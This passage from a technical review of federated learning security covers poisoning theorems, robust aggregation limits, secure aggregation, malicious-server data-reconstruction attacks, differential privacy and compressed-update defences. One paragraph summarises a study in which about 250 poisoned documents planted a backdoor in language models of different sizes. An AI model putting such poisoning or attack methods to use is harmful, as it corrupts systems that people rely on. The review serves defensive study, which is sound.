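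The honest features must be isotropic, meaning that they favour no direction. For any target model, attackers can then make it a resting point of training, with probability at least 1 − 2/d, if

d ≥ 169 · H²/P²

The theorem also requires d ≥ 1,024 and H ≥ 6,272 · d · ln d. It holds for any labelling of the honest records.

The reason is that each honest gradient says very little about the right direction. Let w be the current model and t the true one. In linear regression without noise, a record with features x has the gradient

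((w − t) · x) x

If the features are independent Gaussians with variance 1, these gradients average w − t, so a step against the average moves w straight toward t. But a single gradient lies along its example's feature vector x, which is nearly perpendicular to w − t. The cosine between a single gradient and w − t averages about 0.8/√d for d parameters, or 0.008 for 10,000.

The geometric median gives every gradient a pull of strength 1, whatever its length, so 100 honest records together pull towards the true model with a strength of only 0.8. A single poisoned gradient can pull with strength 1 in any direction the attackers choose. If w is twice as far from t, every honest gradient is twice as long but points the same way, so the combined honest pull is still 0.8.

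Attackers need control over the features to do this. Hoang estimates that flipping labels alone does √d times less harm.

### The proof in four steps

1. A model is a resting point under the geometric median if all the pulls balance at zero. The attackers can achieve this if the honest pulls add up to at most P. They submit P records that the target model fits perfectly, for example random features labelled with the target's own predictions. These gradients are all zero at the target, and a gradient that sits exactly at the median can absorb a pull of up to 1 from any direction. Under the clipped mean, each poisoned gradient instead cancels 1/P of the honest sum.
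2. An honest record's pull, averaged over all possible records, has a length of at most 12/√d.
3. With H random records, the total differs from H times this average by at most 56√(2H · ln d), with probability at least 1 − 2/d.
4. If H is at least 6,272 · d · ln d, the deviation in step 3 is at most H/√d. The honest pulls then add up to at most 13H/√d, which is no more than P when d ≥ 169H²/P².

With 100 honest records for every poisoned one, the threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. Hoang concludes that linear models above this size are highly insecure if trained on web data. But the condition on H then requires about 150 billion honest records and 1.5 billion poisoned ones, so the theorem applies to almost no real regression.

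These numbers reflect loose constants in the proof more than the difficulty of the attack. For Gaussian features and no label noise, the average pull is 0.8/√d instead of 12/√d. With 10,000 parameters and 30,000 honest records, the pulls add up to about 239 in the useful direction and 173 in random directions perpendicular to it, for a combined pull of about 295. So 300 poisoned records, 1% of the number of honest records, could hold the model at the attackers' target.

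Hoang also gives a variant for models with too many parameters to meet the condition on H. It requires

P ≥ 728 · √(H · ln d)

although the steps of the proof lead to a factor of about 1,030. For a million honest records and 1.7 million parameters, the corrected formula asks for 3.9 million poisoned records, nearly four times the honest number. The direct calculation gives about 1,200. In this regime, however, the honest records don't determine the model even without an attack, because many sets of parameters fit all of them.

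### Whether training gets there

The theorem shows that a resting point exists, but training might never reach it. Under the geometric median, the true model in noise-free regression is also a resting point if the H honest participants outnumber the P attackers. All H honest gradients are zero there, so the attackers can't move the median away from zero.

At any point between the true model and the target model, no gradient is zero. A poisoned record with random features then moves the model towards the target only as strongly as an honest record moves it towards the truth, and honest records outnumber poisoned ones. Training that starts between the two models therefore moves towards the true one, so the simplest version of the attack probably fails in practice.

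Federated learning gives attackers a better option, because they see the current model and can choose a new update in every round. They can point all their gradients from the model's current position towards the target. Once their combined pull exceeds that of the honest participants, they can steer the model there instead of waiting for it to happen to reach the target during training.

With the clipped mean, fixed poisoned data can be enough to lead training to the attackers' model. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that clipping the gradients of a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression amounts to minimising a different convex loss. For linear regression this is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. According to *Private Gradient Descent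 for Linear Regression* (2024), the change occurs when the error's size equals the clipping bound divided by the length of the record's feature vector. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so training with a suitable step size will reach the attackers' model if the poisoned data give it a lower loss than any other model.

This argument doesn't extend to neural networks. *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) shows that clipped gradients are not, in general, the gradients of any loss.

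### Larger datasets and neural networks

Participants in federated learning usually average over many records, which makes each honest update more informative. Hoang conjectures that if each honest participant holds N records, the threshold rises to about N · H²/P² (ignoring constants and logarithms), where H and P now count participants. If so, a hundred records per participant would protect a model about a hundred times as large as one record per participant would.

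For a neural network with r outputs, a similar argument suggests a threshold of about r · H²/P². Hoang expects the true threshold to be higher, because the gradients of real networks favour some directions and attackers may not find data that produce the gradient they need. Participants who write their own updates don't need such data. The uneven gradients are a more serious obstacle, and suggest that the effective dimension matters rather than the parameter count.

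Hoang nevertheless suggests that models in highly adversarial settings shouldn't exceed billions of parameters. Evidence from large language models doesn't show the predicted scaling. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in both a 600-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model had more than 20 times as much training data, so under the theorem's formula, in which P is proportional to H/√d, it should have needed about four times as many malicious documents. But planting a backdoor is a much narrower goal than controlling the whole model, so this is only an indirect check of the theorem.

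### Experiments with fewer features

Hoang's experiments test whether a smaller model does better under attack. They use the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which the theorem doesn't cover. The attackers choose their gradients directly and push the model away from the true one at every step.

The first experiments used 5,000 artificial honest records, with 5,000 features for linear regression and 1,000 for logistic regression. The true weight of feature j was 1/√j, and the server trained on only the first d features. As d increased, the model's error fell at first and then rose until it exceeded that of a model with all parameters set to zero. The best number of features was smaller when there were more attackers.

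With the trimmed mean, two poisoned gradients among 5,002 severely damaged linear regression. H²/P² is 6.25 million here, so the attack worked at a model size far below the range the theorem covers. A likely reason is that when a model has almost as many parameters as there are honest records, it can move in some directions with hardly any change in its error on those records. Even a slight bias can then move the model a long way, as with μ = 0.001 in the opening example.

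Attackers caused only part of the increase in error. Even without them, logistic regression overfitted and the median differed from the honest mean. The features were also sorted by importance, which gave the server an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

The second set of experiments, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, avoided this advantage. Hoang turned each image's 784 pixels into d random features and trained a linear classifier with 10d parameters on them, which is equivalent to a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. The server used the trimmed mean on batches of 1,000. The error on new images again fell and then rose as the model grew, and the largest models did very badly with at most 1% of gradients poisoned. The mildest attack poisoned one gradient per batch.

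### Noise and real disagreement

Attackers can hide in the spread of honest updates. Some of this spread is noise from the random choice of records. Participants can reduce that noise by sending a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) explains that averaging over about ten rounds cuts the variance to a tenth, while a small shift that attackers repeat every round keeps its full size and becomes easy to detect.

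Averaging each participant's gradients across rounds works best if the same participants are malicious throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulated three participants over 3,000 rounds, with the malicious role passing from one to another. Training drifted towards poor models because the running averages still contained false gradients from earlier rounds. A phone that joins only once also has no earlier gradients to average.

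Momentum can't remove the part of the spread that comes from real differences in the participants' data. Suppose ten participants train a single parameter, and two prefer the value 1 while eight prefer 0. The server knows that two of the ten are malicious, but not which two. If the malicious ones are among the eight, the average of the honest participants' preferred values is 2/8 = 0.25. If they are the two that prefer 1, the honest average is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so whatever value it picks will be wrong by at least 0.125 in one of them.

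Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this argument into a general limit. They assume that the honest participants' gradients differ from their average g by a mean squared distance of at most

G² + B²‖g‖²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. With f malicious participants among K, no algorithm can guarantee anything unless f/K is below 1/(2 + B²). Even below that share, the honest participants' loss can exceed its minimum by

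(1/(8μ)) · f/(K − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ is again the curvature. In the example with ten participants, G² is 0.1875, B is 0 and μ is 1, so the formula gives about 0.0078. That is exactly the extra loss from missing the best value by 0.125.

The limit on the malicious share is one half when B = 0 and a quarter when B² = 2. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest participants who each held images of only one digit. The trimmed mean, median, geometric median and Krum all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were malicious, even though the server first averaged each update with its nearest neighbours.

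Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, show that simple gradient descent can come within a constant factor of this limit. They treat the aggregate as the honest gradient plus an error, whose squared length is at most ν times the honest disagreement. The coefficient ν depends on the averaging rule. Training then ends with an extra loss of at most

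νG² / (μ(1 − νB²))

provided that νB² is less than 1. With 10 malicious participants out of 100, no rule can have a ν below 0.125. The known guarantees are 0.29 for a rule based on the Huber loss, 1.3 for the trimmed mean and 5.1 for the geometric median.

In the MNIST experiments, with 40 honest participants and one malicious one, the loss settled above its minimum, as the theory predicts. The gap widened when the participants' data differed more or when more participants were malicious.

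### Total variance and largest variance

G² and B² measure disagreement by total variance, which adds up the variance in every direction and can therefore grow with d even if the variance in each direction stays the same. In Hoang's regression, an extreme case, the honest gradients have a total variance of (d + 1)‖w − t‖² when each participant holds one record, so B² is d + 1. A guarantee based on total variance then requires a malicious share below 1/(d + 3), or about 0.1% for a thousand parameters.

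The largest variance in any direction is 2‖w − t‖², whatever the number of parameters. A filter along that direction has an error of order √ε times the square root of this variance, so if ε is small enough, the error is shorter than the true gradient w − t and training keeps moving towards the true model. Hoang leaves open whether the theorem holds for all robust rules. This calculation suggests that it doesn't hold for such a filter when honest records greatly outnumber parameters, as the theorem's condition on H requires.

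Gaucher and colleagues extend their analysis to rules whose error depends on the largest variance. The remaining loss then depends on the largest variance of the honest gradients at the best model instead of on G². They describe the improvement as up to a factor of √d because they compare the largest variance with a measure that lies between it and the total variance. The total variance can be d times the largest, so measured against the total, the improvement can reach a factor of d in squared error, or √d in distance.

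How much a server gains from the filter depends on how the participants disagree. The four honest updates (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a total variance of 1, but the largest variance in any single direction is only 0.5 because the disagreement is spread over two dimensions. If the updates were (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both measures would be 1 and the filter would have no advantage. Hospitals whose updates differ mainly because some treat sicker patients might be closer to the second case.

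The number of participants also limits the gain. The updates of m honest participants can vary around their mean in at most m − 1 independent directions, so the total variance is at most m − 1 times the largest variance in any one direction. For eight honest hospitals, using the largest variance instead of the total can therefore reduce the measured disagreement, expressed as a distance, by a factor of at most √7, or about 2.6, even if the model has a billion parameters.

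## Hiding updates and adding noise

Robust averaging rules require the server to inspect each participant's update, which also lets it try to reconstruct the data behind that update. Secure aggregation hides the updates with cryptography, so the server can recover only their sum. Differential privacy adds noise, so the result reveals little about any one person. Both methods also make it harder to defend against poisoning.

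### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that hides each update behind random numbers that cancel when the updates are summed. Participants first round their updates to whole numbers in a fixed range, and all arithmetic wraps around at an upper limit, like the hours on a clock. Each pair of participants then agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One adds it to its own value and the other subtracts it.

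Suppose the arithmetic wraps around at 100, and participants A, B and C have the values 12, 30 and 45 for one parameter. A and B agree on the number 64, A and C on 21, and B and C on 50.

| Participant | Value | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +64, +21 | 97 |
| B | 30 | −64, +50 | 16 |
| C | 45 | −21, −50 | 74 |

The server adds 97, 16 and 74 to get 187, which wraps around to 87, the sum of the true values. The server can't learn A's value from the 97 alone, because the random masks make every number from 0 to 99 equally likely.

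If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 13 from A and B instead of 42, because C's masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each participant splits the secret key used to make its masks into shares and gives one to each of the others. If a participant goes missing, more than half of them can combine their shares to rebuild its masks. But if C's message was only late, the server could then use the rebuilt masks to unmask it. Each participant therefore also adds a private mask. The others help the server remove either C's pairwise masks or its private one, but never both.

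Participants exchange short random seeds and expand them into masks of length d, so the data needed to agree on masks doesn't grow with model size. With 1,024 participants and about a million 16-bit values, each participant sends 1.73 times as much data as without masks, mostly because each value takes 26 bits so that the sum fits. Dropouts add more overhead because the server has to rebuild masks. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), this work grows with the square of the number of participants and dominates the running time.

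### What the sum still reveals

If a keyboard model has a separate input for each word, the sum of the updates still shows which words people typed. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that the server no longer learns who typed which word. That protects someone who typed a common word, but a rare name or a password may be enough to identify the person who typed it.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, bound the information that the sum of N participants' gradients gives about any one of them. For batches of B records, the bound in bits per round is

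(d*/2) · log₂(N/(N − 1)) + C · d*/((N − 1)B)

Here d* is the rank of the gradients' covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary at all. C depends on the gradients' distribution. For large N, both terms fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. Leakage adds up over rounds, and participants who collude with the server don't count towards N.

If d* is a million, the first term is 500,000 bits for two participants, 7,250 for 100 and 72 for 10,000. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a small CIFAR-10 photograph contains about 1,403 bits. The bound for 100 participants therefore still allows as much information to leak as about five photographs contain, while the first term for 10,000 allows about a twentieth of the information in one.

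The bound depends on d* instead of d, but d* can be far larger than the effective dimension. In the earlier example of a million-parameter model with an effective dimension of 121, d* is a million because the formula counts every direction with any variance. Counting them all is correct for a server that reads the sum exactly, since it can measure tiny differences as well as large ones, but noise or coarse rounding would hide the tiny ones.

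In experiments by Elkordy and colleagues with up to 50 participants and 90,000 parameters, leakage grew with model size, but more slowly than the number of parameters. With more than 20 participants, one round of training with a single gradient per participant leaked less than 5% of the information in a CIFAR-10 batch. They measured leakage with a small neural network, which may have missed some of it. Their theorem also assumes that all participants' data come from the same distribution, and its main condition on the gradients excludes networks with ReLU.

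The signal in the inner-product test for membership depends heavily on the effective dimension, d. For 100 participants with 100 records each, the signal is √(d/10,000) standard deviations. With a million independent directions, it is 10 standard deviations, so the server could tell almost with certainty that somebody in the group held a given record. With an effective dimension of 121, it is only 0.11.

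### When the server alters the model

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that participants send, but the server still chooses the model they train. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, show that a malicious server can use this control to recover a single participant's update. The server sends the real model to that participant and gives the others a version whose gradients are always zero. The masks cancel as usual, leaving only the one participant's update in the sum. The attack works regardless of the number of participants or the strength of the cryptography.

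A less conspicuous version of the attack suppresses the other participants' updates for only a few parameters. In the target's model, the server sets those parameters so that training changes them only when a particular record is present. The attack detected whether the record was present with about 99% accuracy in batches of up to 128 images.

*LOKI* (2023) gives each participant different image filters, which keep their contributions separate in the summed update. The attacking server recovered 76% to 86% of the images held by 100 participants. It had to add parameters for each additional participant, so longer updates help this attacker, which also sets their length.

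Participants can prevent these attacks by checking that they all received the same model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest exchanging signed fingerprints of it, which takes an extra round of messages. Alternatively, participants can compute their masks from both the shared secret and the model they received. If C received a different model than A and B did, its masks would not match theirs, and the server would get a random number instead of the sum. Both methods require participants to know one another's public keys in advance.

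But the server can also send the same altered model to everyone. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes such an attack, which could recover all the participants' data from the sum of their updates over enough rounds, though not necessarily who owned which record. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023), Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues trained the shared model together with a secret decoder, so that it lacked the telltale patterns of a hand-altered model. Their attack, SEER, extracted images from batches of up to 512 and also worked under secure aggregation.

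In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that such attacks can't be both effective and hard to detect in realistic training. If the server adds a layer, standard software either reports an error or ignores the layer. Hand-altered weights often show obvious patterns, such as many neurons with identical weights. The SEER attack depends on batch normalisation and on participants taking a single local step, both of which are uncommon in practical federated learning. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) report that participants can detect four recent attacks, including SEER, from improbable weights and unusual changes in the model's error and gradients.

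These checks suit hospitals better than phones. Carletti and colleagues assume that each participant has kept its own model from the last round it joined, but many phones join only once. Also, the company that runs the server often writes the phone software that would run the checks.

Another defence restricts what the server can read from the sum of the updates. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing an entry only if at least a set number of honest participants contributed to it. However, the server can still see which entries each participant changed. In a model with one input per word, it can therefore tell which words each person typed, including words that nobody else typed.

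### Clip, sum, add noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result, whatever method they use. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and M a training procedure that includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results, the definition requires

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^(privacy budget) · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

where δ is a very small probability. With a privacy budget of 1, including a person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With a budget of 10, the factor is about 22,000.

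Federated averaging needs two additions to meet this definition, clipping and noise:

1. Each participant shrinks its update to a length of at most 1, as in norm clipping.
2. The server adds up the n updates.
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 1, to each of the d coordinates.
4. It divides the result by n.

Adding or removing one participant changes the sum by at most 1, which the noise can hide. The amount of noise in each coordinate doesn't depend on the size of the model, but noise must be added to every coordinate, so with d parameters and n participants, the noise in the average has a length of about √d/n.

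| Participants | d = 1,000 | d = 1,000,000 | d = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 100 | 3,162 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 | 316 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. With a million parameters and 100 participants, the noise is at least ten times as long as that average, but with 10,000 participants it can be as little as a tenth as long. A model with four times as many parameters needs twice as many participants to keep the noise the same length. Each round uses up part of the privacy budget, so longer training requires more noise per round.

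Zhao and colleagues say that federated learning between institutions usually has 5 to 10 participants, which is far too few for this kind of averaging. But hospitals mainly need to protect individual patients, not each hospital's whole dataset. They can clip the gradient of each record instead, so n is the number of records. If ten hospitals use 1,000 records each, n = 10,000. This assumes each patient has only one record.

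### Why large models can still learn

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models with clipping and noise. The larger models did better than the smaller ones at the same privacy budget, even though by the calculation above a model with hundreds of millions of parameters should barely learn. Their data were in one place, so they could use batches much larger than a group of ten participants.

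One explanation is that most of the noise lands in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions. Near a good model, noise that moves the parameters by v_i in direction i raises the error by about

½ · Σ h_i · v_i²

where h_i is the curvature, or how sharply the error rises in that direction. With 100 participants and a learning rate of 1, each v_i² averages 1/10,000. If the curvature is 1 in all of a million directions, one round of noise raises the error by 50. If it is 1 in 100 directions and 0.00001 in the rest, the curvatures add up to only about 110, and the error rises by 0.0055. The noise is ten units long in both cases.

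*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) found that gradients during fine-tuning lie mostly in a few directions. It also proved that the error added by the noise doesn't have to grow with d if the gradients are small enough in the remaining directions. Pretraining probably helps because the model already works and needs only limited adjustments, so the result may not apply to a large model trained from scratch. Training also still needs many participants when the effective dimension is low. With ten participants instead of 100, the error in the second case rises by 0.55.

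### Who adds the noise

A dishonest server can leave out the noise. To protect themselves, participants can each add the full noise to their own update before sending it, which is called local differential privacy. The n separate noises add up, and the average has noise of length √(d/n). For a million parameters and 10,000 participants, this is 10, a hundred times as much as when the server adds the noise.

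Secure aggregation allows a compromise in which each of the n participants adds noise with variance 1/n, so that the sum has a variance of 1. This noise is too weak to protect a single update, but the server sees only the sum. If the server sends all the other participants an altered model that suppresses their updates, the honest ones still add their share of the noise. Pasquini and colleagues note that the server then knows whose data any information it still extracts came from.

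Google is moving from this arrangement to trusted hardware, which uses processors that isolate a program from the machine's operator and let outsiders verify which program is running. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how the keyboard combines secure aggregation with differential privacy, while *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the cryptographic way of distributing the noise fragile and resource-intensive.

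*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data that only approved programs on such hardware can process. Outsiders can inspect a public log of these programs. Gboard models trained this way are more accurate, have smaller privacy budgets and train faster than before. But unlike in the original idea of federated learning, the data leave the phone, although in encrypted form.

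The guarantee depends on how well the hardware isolates the computation. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026), by the platform's developers, identifies indirect leaks that an insider could use to get around differential privacy.

### Why privacy gets in the way of robust rules

If the server receives only the sum, it can't compute a median, run Krum or filter along the direction of largest variance. In the example with three participants, A could add 50 to its value before masking it. The server would get 37 instead of 87 and couldn't detect the change. It can't enforce norm clipping either and has to rely on participants to clip their own updates.

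Under local differential privacy, the server does see individual updates, but the noise lets attackers shift the aggregate much further. An update with a million parameters and a length of 1 has a typical coordinate of about 0.001. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate makes the honest updates about 1,000 times as spread out. If a fifth of the participants are malicious, they can then shift the coordinate-wise median by a distance of 320, although no honest update was longer than 1 before the noise. Krum's guarantee also fails, because with 20 attackers among 100 participants it would require the true gradient to have a length of about 36,000.

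A trusted server could apply the robust rule before adding noise, but it might then need more noise. Suppose 50 participants send 0 for some parameter and 51 send 1. If one participant switches from 1 to 0, the median drops from 1 to 0, while the mean changes by only 1/101. In the worst case, hiding any one participant's effect therefore takes much more noise with the median than with the mean.

Differential privacy offers some protection against poisoning because it limits how much any one participant can change the model. But the limit weakens quickly as more attackers work together. With a privacy budget of 1, one attacker can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, while 20 attackers can make it up to 485 million times as likely. These figures again leave out δ.

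### Checking updates without seeing them

Participants can prove that an update obeys a rule without revealing the update. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to limit an update's length and its largest entry. Its protocol takes three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier system with 1,000 participants, but requires about 1.6 times as much computation from each participant. The tested settings allow for at most 5% malicious participants and 5% dropouts. The privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol, so it doesn't cover a server that alters the model.

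This restores norm clipping but not the median or the filter. Attackers can still send any update within the limits, including one that shifts every coordinate slightly or adds a backdoor.

More complicated checks usually require several parties to compute on the hidden updates together. *SLVR* (2025) does this to test updates on validation data that the participants supply. *PRoVeFL* (2026) uses two or more servers and assumes that at least one is honest. Ma and colleagues object that real systems nearly always have a single server. A company that runs both servers can rarely keep them properly separate, and bringing in an outside operator adds engineering work and risk.

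### RAIN

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, try to combine privacy and robustness by using only the sign of each coordinate:

1. Each participant clips its update, adds Gaussian noise and keeps only a +1 or −1 for each coordinate.
2. It splits these signs into two random-looking shares and sends one to each of two servers. Neither share reveals anything alone.
3. The servers shuffle the updates to hide who sent which. In principle, this anonymity allows participants to add less noise for the same privacy budget.
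4. Still working on shares, the servers compute the fraction of signs in each update that differ from a reference direction, which comes from about 100 public examples.
5. They give less weight to updates that differ more, and none to those beyond a threshold.

The threshold is the median fraction plus a multiple of the typical deviation from it. Suppose five updates differ from the reference in 40%, 42%, 44%, 46% and 60% of their signs. The median is 44% and the typical deviation is 2 points, so a multiplier of about 1.5 gives a threshold of 47%. The first four updates get weights of 0.44, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.06, and the last gets a weight of 0.

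In tests with 20% malicious participants, noise and shuffling lowered the accuracy of most existing defences by 40 to 50 points or more. RAIN kept about 80% accuracy on MNIST digits even when 90% of participants were malicious. No rule that relies only on the updates could do this, since most of them would be false, but RAIN also relies on its public examples.

Li and colleagues compared its costs with those of two other private systems, FLGuard and Camel.

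| System | Data sent per participant, MNIST | The same, Fashion-MNIST | Server time, MNIST | The same, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLGuard | 64 KB | 824 KB | 5.3 s | 7.5 s |
| Camel | 26 KB | 28 KB | 0.95 s | 0.99 s |
| RAIN | 25 KB | 76 KB | 0.91 s | 0.98 s |

These are small models, and the servers' work grows in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of participants.

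The privacy claims are weaker than they appear because the central lemma covers only one coordinate at a time. The guarantee for the whole update can be weaker by a factor of up to d, the number of coordinates. The lemma also assumes that a coordinate's typical size is at least twice the largest change the protected data can make to it. This may hold when the protected data is one record among many, but not when it is a participant's whole dataset, which determines the coordinate's entire value.

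If participants instead add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a whole update of length 1, the signs again become less reliable as the number of parameters grows. With a million parameters, a typical sign is correct only 50.04% of the time. Either server could also work out the shuffled order, because both derive it from the same random seed in Li and colleagues' algorithm, although Li and colleagues say that neither server learns it. The secret shares would still hide the updates from either server alone, but if the servers collude, only the participants' own noise protects them.

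The robustness tests leave out an obvious attack, in which attackers who know the public reference direction copy it and reverse only the signs they care about. The strongest attack tested scales false updates to the same length as noisy honest ones, which gains nothing against a system that discards length. Suppose noise flips 15% of an honest participant's signs, roughly the rate that the lemma allows. Attackers who add no noise could then reverse 15% of the reference signs and receive as much weight as an honest participant whose signs matched the reference before noise was added. Attackers can all reverse the same signs, so their changes would not average out the way random honest errors mostly do.

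## Sending fewer numbers: projections and predictions

If errors and leaks grow with the number of values in an update, one remedy is to work with fewer values. The server can compress the updates before it looks for malicious ones, but this can't improve privacy because participants still send the full update. Participants can also train a small adapter instead of the full model, or send their models' predictions on public examples instead of the parameters.

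### Filtering a shorter copy of the updates

The RandEigen filter multiplies every update by a random matrix before it searches for outliers. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to rules that use distances to give each participant a single weight, such as Krum and the geometric median. The server shortens every update to k numbers, runs the rule on the short versions to get the weights, and uses those weights to average the full updates.

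The K updates and all their weighted averages lie in a space of at most K dimensions, however many parameters the model has. With probability at least 1 − q, a random projection changes every squared length in that space by a factor between 1 − τ and 1 + τ, provided that

k ≥ (18/τ²) · (K + 2 ln(2/q))

Zuo and colleagues prove that the rule's guaranteed squared error grows by a factor of at most (1 + τ)/(1 − τ), which does not include the number of parameters, d. They also prove that training still converges, though to a larger remaining error.

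Projection makes the filter faster but loosens its error guarantee, though they call the speed-up almost free. With their 50 participants, 100 rounds and k = 4,096, τ has to be about 0.55 for the projection to work in all 100 rounds with 99% probability, so the squared error could be 3.5 times as large. Lowering that factor to 1.1 would take a k of about 554,000. Even with projection, the underlying error is still a multiple of the total variance of the honest updates, which can grow with d.

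On CIFAR-10, projection cut Krum's running time from about 8 seconds to 0.07. Projection adds more calculations than it saves, so the speedup more likely comes from hardware that can do one large matrix multiplication in parallel. An eighth of the entries in the random matrix are non-zero, so each parameter contributes to about 512 of the 4,096 projected numbers. Projecting 50 updates therefore takes about 25,600 additions per parameter, while computing all the pairwise distances without projection takes about 1,225 multiplications per parameter.

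Accuracy mostly changed by a few points, but Bulyan lost up to 7 points when 30% of participants were malicious, a larger share than it is designed to tolerate. Bulyan's second step examines each parameter separately. A random projection mixes the parameters together, so the compressed version can't carry out that step as designed.

### An attack in the discarded directions

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compresses each update to two numbers, its positions along the two directions in which the updates vary most. The server groups nearby points, identifies the honest group using a few participants known to be honest, and averages that group's full updates.

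Projecting updates to two numbers can't preserve every distance between them. If the server keeps only the first two coordinates and an honest update is (1, 2, 0, 0), an attacker can send (1, 2, 30, 0). The two are identical after projection, but the false update shifts the average. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. The attackers knew the rule and the honest updates, and they simulated the filter to decide how much they could change their own updates without being filtered out.

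| Malicious participants | Plain averaging | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Up to 60% | 73.1% | 94.7% |

The first row provides little evidence about the defence, since plain averaging also held up well. In the second row, most participants may be malicious, so the defence depends on the server knowing some honest ones. This assumption is more realistic for a group of hospitals than for phones.

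The server chooses the two directions after it receives the updates, which limits how large an attack can stay hidden. If 20 of 100 participants send the value 30 in the third coordinate, they add 0.2 × 0.8 × 30² = 144 to the variance there. If that exceeds the variance in either direction the server would otherwise keep, the server keeps the third coordinate instead and can detect the attack. If a fraction ε of participants all send the same shift, they can move the mean by at most about √(ελ₂/(1 − ε)) without being exposed, where λ₂ is the second-largest variance. With 100 participants and a million independent parameters, each with variance σ², λ₂ is about 10,000σ², so 20 attackers could hide a shift of 50σ.

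A random projection preserves the distances between updates only if the attackers don't know the matrix when they write their updates. Otherwise they can choose a change that the matrix maps to zero. Zuo and colleagues suggest using a new matrix in every round, which the server should draw after the updates arrive.

### Adapters

LoRA, the adapter method that adds a product AB to a fixed weight matrix, shortens the message because the participant sends only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each. The participant therefore sends 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, which is 256 times fewer.

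Any error proportional to √d then shrinks by a factor of 16, if the spread of each number stays the same. Attackers who make up a fifth of the participants could move the median by 82σ instead of 1,311σ. But the spread may change, and an error in A affects the model only after multiplication by B. Averaging A and B separately also introduces an error. If A and B are single numbers, and two participants send (1, 2) and (3, 4), the averages are 2 and 3, which multiply to 6 instead of 7, the average of the two products.

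Even for a message this short, the theorem behind the filter requires impractically many participants. With d = 65,536 and ε = 0.2, (d/ε) · ln d is about 3.6 million for a single matrix. Small adapters have also leaked whole sentences and carried backdoors, as earlier sections described.

### How Cronus shares predictions

Chang and colleagues object to sharing parameters for other reasons besides their number. Parameters expose the inside of the model to anyone who reads them. Federated averaging also overwrites each participant's model with the aggregate, so a harmful change takes effect immediately, and it forces everyone to use the same network design. In Cronus, participants exchange predictions instead:

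1. Each participant trains its own model on its own data, without any exchange.
2. It applies the model to a shared set of unlabelled public examples and sends the server a list of class probabilities for each one.
3. For each public example separately, the server filters out unusual predictions and averages the rest.
4. Each participant continues training on its private data and on the public examples, with the averaged predictions as labels. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.

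In distillation, one model trains on another's predictions, which allows participants to use different networks. On shopping records with 100 classes, four participants whose models had no hidden layer reached 70.1% accuracy when collaborating only with each other and 78.1% when twelve participants with larger networks joined them. Those twelve gained 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with working in groups of four.

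The next table shows accuracy with 16 to 32 honest participants and no attackers.

| Data | Alone | Cronus | FedAvg | All data pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 87.5% | 91.1% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| MNIST digits | 92.8% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Shopping records | 76.3% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 66.8% | 80.1% | 88.4% | 90.2% |

Cronus kept 43% of the improvement that FedAvg brought on house numbers and 78% on shopping records. On CIFAR-10 it ended 8 points behind.

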